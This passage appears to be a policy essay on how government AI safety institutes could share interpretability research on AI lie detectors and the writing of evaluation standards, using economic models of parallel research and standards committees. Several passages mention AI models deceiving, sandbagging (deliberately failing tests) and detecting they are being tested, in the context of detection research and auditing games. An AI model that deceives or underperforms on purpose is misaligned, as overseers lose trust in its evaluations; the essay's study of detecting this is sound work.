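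- An **activation oracle** is a second AI model that learns to answer questions about the first one's internal numbers.

Any of these interpretability methods might fail. AISI's *Interpretability*, a list of problems that the Alignment Project wants outsiders to study, asks whether lie detectors detect an intention to deceive or only the difference between true and false statements. The second kind might raise an alarm whenever a model wrote lines for a dishonest character in a play. Sparse autoencoders can have "holes", so a feature that usually marks deception may not activate in some cases. Researchers also tend to interpret a feature by looking at the words that activate it, a method that may stop working if future models do more of their reasoning without words.

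One working lie detector for AI models could serve every institute. No one has built one yet, so trying a second approach adds another chance of success, whereas repeating a hacking test checks a result that someone already has.

### Several attempts at once

The economist Richard Nelson studied a similar problem for the US Air Force. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended working on several designs at once in the early, cheap stages of a project. The case for this was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

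*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes a fighter aircraft example from Nelson's 1961 article on parallel R&D. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one aircraft, and chooses a good design if it has found one.

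| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes costs less overall than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. The last row comes from Scherer's objection that Nelson had compared only prototypes built at the same time. In this plan, the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first is poor, so it spends less but waits longer. This is the best of the four plans if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

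Delay is probably a serious drawback in interpretability research, because the models keep changing. An institute that spent a year on each of three approaches, one after another, would try the third on models that didn't exist when it started the first. However, Scherer also found that running projects in sequence becomes more attractive when researchers learn something from one that helps with the next.

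Early rankings of competing methods can be unreliable. During the Second World War, American officials supported five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, and their ranking of the methods changed several times. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the officials cancelled the planned centrifuge factory less than a year later.

Now suppose that three teams each have a 30% chance of building a reliable lie detector. If their approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

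$$1 - (1-0.3)^3 = 0.657$$

The chance depends heavily on how the approaches are related.

| What the three teams do | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Use one approach, which works for all of them or none | 30% |
| Use different approaches that one obstacle could defeat | 47% |
| Use independent approaches | 66% |
| Use different approaches, only one of which can be right | 90% |

The second row assumes a 50% chance that something defeats every approach, such as future models using concepts that people can't understand. Without that obstacle, each approach has a 60% chance of working. In the last row, each failure makes the remaining approaches more likely to work. This can happen because basic research sometimes has only one right method and nobody knows in advance which it is, as Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*.

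An approach that is unlikely to succeed can still be a good use of a team. If the most promising approach has a 30% chance of success, adding an independent one with a 10% chance raises the chance that at least one succeeds by 7 percentage points. Assigning the team to the most promising approach instead would be better only if it raised that approach's chance of success by more than 7 points.

How many approaches should the institutes pay for? Let $V$ be the value of a success, $p$ each approach's chance of success and $c$ its cost. If the approaches are independent, the $n$th is worth funding when:

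$$V\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} > c$$

Shared funding matters most for approaches that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose a lie detector would be worth £10 million to each of the Network's ten members, and each approach costs £2 million. If each approach has a 30% chance of succeeding, the members together should fund eight, but a member that counted only its own benefit would fund two. If each has a 10% chance, the members together should fund 16, but a member acting alone would fund none.

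### Why researchers crowd together

Researchers who each choose the most promising approach may all choose the same one. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes imaginary chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They all agree which of two methods is more likely to work, so they all use it, and if it fails, nobody has tried the other.

Kitcher's chemists do better if they want a prize. When many of them use the popular method, each has only a small chance of winning, so some will switch. Suppose the popular method has a 30% chance of working and the other has a 15% chance, only one of them can work, and a few people are enough to give either method nearly its full chance. In Kitcher's model, 12 prize-seekers would then split into eight on the popular method and four on the other.

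Scientists often give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this rule distributes effort especially well when later successes add little to the first.

Dasgupta and Maskin were less optimistic. They modelled two rivals competing for a winner-take-all prize and found that the rivals chose projects that were too similar. Suppose two teams use the same familiar method, which has a 30% chance of working for both. If it works, they toss a coin for the prize, so each has a 15% chance of winning. If one team switched to an unusual, independent method with a 15% chance of success, it would win only about 13% of the time, because the teams would still toss a coin if both methods worked. The team therefore doesn't switch, although switching would raise the chance that somebody succeeds from 30% to about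 40%. The benefit would go to its rival, whose chance of winning would rise to about 28%.

If a third team used the familiar method, each team's chance would be only 10%, and a team would do better to switch to the unusual one. So competition for credit spreads researchers out, but sometimes only after too many have chosen the same method. A government can pay a team to try the unusual method before that happens.

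Government institutes may also help with approaches that need many people. In Kitcher's model, one researcher who leaves a popular method may achieve nothing alone, so everyone stays with it. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory whose director can move the whole group to another method. If an approach needs ten people and a lot of computing power, one institute's team may succeed where researchers on ten small, separate grants would not.

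### Can sharing end the search too early?

Researchers can also abandon a good approach because they hear about one another's bad luck. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favour the new treatment try it. It is better, but both happen to get slightly discouraging results. After all four share their findings, even the most hopeful puts the chance at only 46%. All four then use the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one. If the most hopeful researcher had not heard the other's result, they would still have put the chance at 56% and carried on.

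Zollman then simulated larger groups. Groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbours found the better treatment more often than those in which everyone heard from everyone else, but they took longer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with different numbers and found that this result holds only in rather narrow conditions. Zollman's better treatment had worked 50.1% of the time, against 50% for the old one. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the benefit of sharing less fell below 2 percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little. With 100 researchers, full sharing led to the right answer 99% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while limited sharing always led to it but took 1,977.

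The effect was strongest with few researchers, little data and options that were hard to tell apart. Unfortunately, interpretability research at the institutes fits that description. But Rosenstock and colleagues object that withholding data is a strange remedy when data are already scarce. They would rather have some researchers keep testing an approach that looks worse, or have everyone agree on how much evidence they need before giving up on an approach.

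In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes had done better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That was a reasonable choice for one team, but if every team had made it, nobody would have found out whether a better version could fix the problem. Other teams should reconsider a method after a published result like this, but at least one should have the money to continue.

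### What Britain's institute does

The British institute's Model Transparency team studies why AI models may become harder to oversee. A mid-2026 job advertisement, AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles among the team's possible methods. The team experiments on open-weight models and reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe, sometimes before the models are released.

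In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). It used an "auditing game", in which one group prepares models that may have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. The institute also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that month. *Loss of Oversight*, published by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues in May 2026, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how the ability to audit and monitor AI systems may change.

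The Alignment Project's list of problems includes several on which AISI knew of no earlier work. For example, researchers could combine a probe with an interrogation of the model, or test whether current methods can explain a superhuman chess program, which may use concepts that no human player knows.

The British team has reasoning traces from several companies. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working through a problem, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The advertisement doesn't state whether companies also provide the internal numbers of their closed models, which probes and sparse autoencoders require.

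The companies have that access to their own models, and far more computing power. In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Google DeepMind has released free sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models. University researchers usually have much less computing power, although the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American public project, lets them run experiments remotely inside large open-weight models. The British institute pays most of its recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, well below what the leading companies offer. It probably can't beat those companies at inventing methods for their own models.

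### What can a government institute add?

An institute can probably contribute most by independently checking other people's claims. A lie detector that works on one model may fail on the next, so Kitcher's assumption that everyone can recognise a correct answer may not hold here. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* that giving credit for being first discourages researchers from repeating one another's work. Companies also have a commercial reason to present their methods favourably, and they can't normally look inside a rival's closed model. A government can pay researchers to do checks that earn them little credit, and AISI promises its researchers freedom from "product pressure".

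Institutes can do much of this checking on open-weight models. If Anthropic published a lie detector, a British or Japanese team could rebuild it for an open-weight model and see whether it still worked. Open-weight models have recently been only months behind closed ones in hacking skill, so the results may not be far out of date. A success would not prove that the detector worked on Anthropic's own model, so the institutes would still need the company's help to check that. Universities can study the same open-weight models, so an institute has an advantage mainly when the model is too large for a university's computers.

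An institute could also develop **neglected approaches**, since it can support a full team for several years without expecting a product. But if several governments share a fund with one list of problems and one set of judges, applicants will write proposals to suit that list, and the projects may become too alike. Canada and Australia, which contribute to the Alignment Project, could avoid this by spending part of their money on good proposals that the project's British list leaves out.

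### What to divide

The institutes should divide the work that every approach needs. One institute could train sparse autoencoders for each major open-weight model and share them, which would spare the others the most expensive step. Another could maintain the software for reading and changing a model's internal numbers. Members with spare computing power could lend it to those that have good ideas but not enough computing power to pursue them. As with shared testing software, a second team should occasionally build its own version to catch faults.

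Test models are also worth sharing. One institute could prepare ten copies of an open-weight model, train four of them to fail chemistry tests on purpose, and send all ten to its partners without revealing which four. The partners' scores would be comparable because they would all be testing their methods on the same models. A different institute should prepare the models each year, or researchers may develop methods that detect only the kinds of flaws one group thinks to hide.

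The approaches themselves should run in parallel. If three institutes each have a team large enough to make a serious attempt, one could work on probes, another on activation oracles and the third on something the companies have neglected. Each should publish its failures as well as its successes, and keep going until an agreed review date unless the evidence against its approach is overwhelming. At the review, they could close the weakest project and move its staff to a new one, which would give them some of the savings from Scherer's one-after-another plan.

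If an approach appears to work, the other teams should stop competing with it for a while and try to make it fail, using models its inventors have never seen. Otherwise, governments might rely on a faulty lie detector and allow the release of a deceptive model.

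## How can institutes share the work of writing standards?

If a lie detector still works after those attacks, someone has to write instructions for using it, so that testers in Nairobi and Paris get the same result when they test the same model. Institutes can try several research approaches at once and keep whichever works, but they need one set of instructions in the end.

### From a finding to a formal standard

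People often use "standard" to mean any official advice on testing. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) separates voluntary guidelines, which an agency can issue alone, from standards in the strict sense, which need consensus and a recognised body's approval. A research finding may pass through several kinds of document, each controlled by a different body.

| Document | Who decides what goes in it | Who has to follow it |
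|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The institute that publishes it | Nobody |
| NIST guideline | NIST, after public comment | Nobody |
| Network guide | The ten members, by agreement | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC standard | National standards bodies | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, in a process the AI Office ran | Developers that sign it |
| European standard for the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC, at the European Commission's request | Nobody directly, but following it can count as evidence of compliance |

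ISO and IEC, private organisations that publish international standards, have a joint subcommittee on AI called JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Each country has one representative body in ISO, usually its national standards organisation. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) explains that an AI safety institute therefore has to advise that body or persuade it to nominate one of the institute's experts. Once SC 42 agrees on a draft of a full international standard, at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve it, according to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2025). The national bodies then vote on the final text under the same rule.

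NIST tries to speed up standards writing with "zero drafts". It collects opinions on a topic, writes a thorough draft and gives it to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). A planned zero draft on AI testing would go first to the American committee that deals with SC 42. If SC 42 took it up, NIST would then have no more influence than a typical contributor, even though it has the best links to standards bodies of any institute.

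In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards that support the AI Act. They can adopt SC 42's texts, as they did with its AI vocabulary in 2023. A draft amendment from ISO/IEC (2025) would add generative AI to that vocabulary, but the European version isn't due until March 2027. The EU needed something sooner for the most capable models, so it published a code of practice in July 2025. Until a European standard is ready, developers can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

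### Why two standards can be worse than one

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in a hacking test every time it tries. Its average score is 20% under a standard that allows one attempt per task, but about 89% under a standard that allows ten attempts and counts any success. If two equally capable models were tested under these different standards, a minister comparing their scores might conclude that one was far more dangerous than the other.

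Governments could at least compare models if they were all tested under one standard, whichever it was. Adding a second, incompatible standard makes the results under both harder to use, unlike repeating a test on a model, which adds evidence. Developers may also have to run the tests for both standards.

If all institutes use one standard, they may all repeat its mistakes. The Network's guide deals with this by separating how testers score answers from how they obtain them. Testers should always score answers in comparable ways, but they can change the prompt to suit a model if they want to measure the most it can do.

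Institutes can sometimes translate results between standards too, using what Farrell and Simcoe (2011) call converters in *Four Paths to Compatibility*. An institute that keeps the records of all ten attempts can work out the score for a single attempt, so a partner with the stricter rule can still use its results. An institute that ran only one attempt can't reliably convert its score into a ten-attempt score. When institutes can't agree on a rule, they should at least agree to keep detailed records.

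### Committees and leaders

Agreement takes time, so instead of negotiating, one institute could publish its own method and hope the others follow. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares these two routes. Suppose the American centre prefers method X and the EU's AI Office prefers method Y. The values below are invented.

| Outcome | Value to the Americans | Value to the Europeans |
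|---|---|---|
| Both use X | 7 | 5 |
| Both use Y | 5 | 7 |
| Each uses its own method | 2 | 2 |

Both sides would rather use the other's method than have two methods, but each has a reason to hold out for its own.

Under market leadership, each side decides in every round whether to publish its method or wait. If one publishes first, the other follows. If both publish in the same round, they are stuck with two methods. In a committee, each side decides in every round whether to insist or give way. If both insist, they meet again, and if both give way, they toss a coin.

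Suppose also that each round of delay loses 10% of the value, and that each side chooses its odds of acting so that the other can't gain by changing its own. The results are:

| | Market leadership | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a common method | 67% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Average value to each side | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The committee takes nearly twice as long but is still worth more, because it never produces two methods. Farrell and Saloner's model gave the same result, even after they allowed for the value of speed. The example assumes, however, that each round of delay reduces a standard's value by a steady 10%. If a new kind of AI agent made both methods obsolete after the second round, a committee that was still arguing would have produced nothing.

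Farrell and Saloner also found that a committee does better if its members can act alone while the talks continue. Farrell and Simcoe cite a similar idea, the motto of the engineers who write internet protocols: "rough consensus and running code". These engineers want broad agreement before they try things out, but they don't wait for a committee to settle every detail.

### From San Diego to Seoul

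The Network's first guide came from such a mixture. In December 2025 the American centre hosted the members in San Diego to look for good practices in automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers. On 30 January 2026 the centre published its own draft on this, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

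The Network published its points of agreement two weeks after the American draft. Besides the point about languages and cultures, the AI Security Institute lists seven:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Adjust the test to its purpose, such as finding a model's best or its typical performance.
- Check the quality of the work, even when money is short.
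- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- State the uncertainty and make the test realistic.

NIST said this consensus reflected many of the American centre's own efforts, including the draft. That is plausible, since the centre's staff were probably already writing the draft when they hosted the meeting. But the points are so general that most experienced testers would have agreed to them anyway.

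Britain, as coordinator, agreed to lead the work of turning them into detailed advice. The Network completed the resulting paper, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July. It is for independent testers who use existing evaluations rather than writing their own. It advises them to first define exactly what they want to measure, then check that a benchmark measures it, isn't too easy and hasn't leaked into the model's training data. If an AI model scores the answers, testers should compare a representative sample of its scores with people's.

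Testers should also split the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Without a separate set for scoring, they might tune the prompts to particular questions and get a score that the model couldn't repeat on new ones.

This has a cost for small benchmarks. If a benchmark has 200 questions, the final set might contain only 50. A model that scores 80% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 6 points on all 200. (The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and accept that the number of questions matters more.)

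Finally, testers should keep full logs and record the model's version, its provider and every setting. They should read some of the logs to look for cheating, misunderstood instructions and signs that the model detected the test. They should also compare early results with published scores, because a provider may serve a weaker version of the model than the one the developer tested.

#### What came from NIST, and what is missing

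The guide closely follows the first two parts of the American draft, NIST AI 800-2, and takes testers through much the same steps. Its three principles for designing a test (comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled costs) also come from NIST. The guide links to the January draft, so the members may have to revise it if NIST changes the text.

Other members also contributed to the guide. The three-way split comes from Britain's method for drawing out a model's abilities, and some advice on scoring and business objectives comes from a Singaporean starter kit. The guide recommends both Inspect, the British testing tool, and Moonshot, the Singaporean one.

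The members' guide leaves out most of what the third part of the American draft covers. It doesn't explain how to interpret results, and it adds little to the agreed points about describing each evaluation separately and writing clear findings. It also gives no specific practice for testing in different languages, although the members had agreed in February that this mattered.

The guide does not cover tests of safeguards, AI agents, how a model tends to behave, or how much a model helps people. The AI Security Institute says further guidance will pay particular attention to agents. By July, individual members had published papers on three of the five open questions from February. The other two were whether testers should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, and how flexible a template for reports should be. The guide also leaves open which steps a tester with little money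 should prioritize.

### Three groups that could write standards

The Network is only one group that could write standards. In 2024 Fort compared three possible groups on how quickly they could write and revise standards, how widely people would accept those standards, and how much technical expertise each group had.

| Group | Fort's ratings (speed, acceptance, expertise) | Position in late 2026 |
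|---|---|---|
| Institutes in like-minded countries | High, low, high | The Network has one guide but no formal standard |
| The United States and China, perhaps with others | Medium, medium, high | No known joint drafting between institutes; both countries take part in SC 42 |
| All countries in SC 42 | Low, high, low | SC 42 is working on a specification for testing generative AI |

Fort's ratings for speed have proved fairly accurate. The Network's members completed their guide about seven months after San Diego. Voting on the proposal for SC 42's project on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, had ended by 10 June 2025, according to ISO/IEC. A year later, ISO still listed the project at an early stage, with a first draft from a working group. The Network had an easier task, though, because its guide is narrower and didn't have to pass a vote of national bodies.

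The acceptance ratings are harder to check, but SC 42 certainly reaches more countries. When it met in Singapore in April 2026, the hosts expected more than 35 national bodies, including those of China and the United States. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents ISO/IEC 42119-8 as Singapore's proposal and reports that it builds on the country's own testing tools. So the United States isn't the only Network member that turns its domestic work into international drafts.

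Price also affects who can use a standard. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for a 34-page specification on testing AI systems, published in November 2025, while the Network's guide is free. Fort thought the institutes could make standards more widely available because, unlike ISO and IEC, they don't depend on selling them.

Fort suggested that like-minded institutes could write a standard first and submit it to SC 42 later. This looks like the best option, since the institutes could correct mistakes while the text was still easy to change. The Network has no vote in SC 42, so a member's national body would have to propose the text.

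Cooperation between the American and Chinese institutes looks less likely than it did in 2024, because the American centre's mandate now describes some foreign AI systems as belonging to "adversaries". SC 42 may be a more realistic place for the two countries to agree on technical terms and methods.

Some subjects aren't ready for any of these groups to standardise. Fort gives shared methods for interpretability as an example of what SC 42 could standardise, but also cites a NIST plan that lists interpretability among the topics needing more basic research. A standard for lie detectors would be premature while researchers are still looking for one that works. But agreement is harder once companies have built products around rival methods. Farrell and Simcoe report that delays at the internet's main standards body grew as the internet became commercial. They also note that companies have little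 reason to help with very early standards, so these depend on universities and government laboratories.

### One drafter or ten?

Within the Network, one institute could write each draft for the others to review, or all ten could write it together. The review approach takes less staff time. Nine institutes spending five days each on a review would use 45 days, while 20 half-day drafting meetings attended by all ten would use 100, not counting the writing itself. A small institute can usually spare five days for a review, and a single author can keep the terms consistent.

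Joint drafting is better when members disagree about what a standard should cover. Reviewers tend to correct what is on the page, and may not notice a missing subject or feel able to ask for a different structure. Joint drafting is also useful when several members each know something the likely leader doesn't, such as how safeguards fail in their languages.

The main objection to a lead drafter is that its companies, language and laws will shape the result. The American centre has an open interest in the result, because the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. It may therefore leave out a practice that European regulators want. Its draft also drew on its experience with leading American AI organisations, which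 know a great deal about testing but would have to follow the rules.

This influence remains in SC 42. MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI benchmarks, is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, and two related standards cite its benchmarks as examples. Fort warned that industry could capture the process because most national standards bodies lack deep expertise in AI, and suggested that the institutes advise those bodies.

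Open review is one answer to the objection. Anyone could comment on NIST AI 800-2, and civil rights groups did in the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Princeton researchers sent a much more technical response, the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail on the same tasks, which its users could learn to avoid, or it might fail unpredictably. A single run can't show which, so the researchers wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

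The Network's guide recommends repeated runs, but only as far as the budget allows. It mentions the Princeton research only as further reading on agents. The members may have had good reasons for this, but outsiders can't follow the argument, and the American centre did not plan to publish the comments it received. Most accredited standards bodies must formally answer good-faith objections, according to Farrell and Simcoe. The Network could adopt the same rule and publish the objections and answers, leaving out anything sensitive.

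A second way to share the work is to try out a draft standard in several countries before finishing it. Three institutes could each use the draft to test the same open-weight model without consulting one another. If their scores differed by more than chance would explain, the instructions would probably be too vague. At least one trial should be in a language other than English. In the 2025 joint tests, an AI judge missed many unacceptable answers in Japanese. A tester who checked the judge only on English answers might think they had followed the standard and never discover this problem.

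Trials do less to resolve differences in law. The EU's code of practice requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and that others can reproduce them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions this requirement only in a footnote. The AI Office could add an annex that matches each practice to a duty under the code. A developer could then use much of the same evidence in the EU and the US, though each would still decide for itself whether to accept the results.

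Rotating the lead, as with joint tests, would also keep one country's habits from shaping every document. The next test of open review may be NIST's draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, a subject the Network's guide left out. The other institutes can still try the draft's methods and send comments, and their objections will be much easier to address before the Network bases a guide on the draft.
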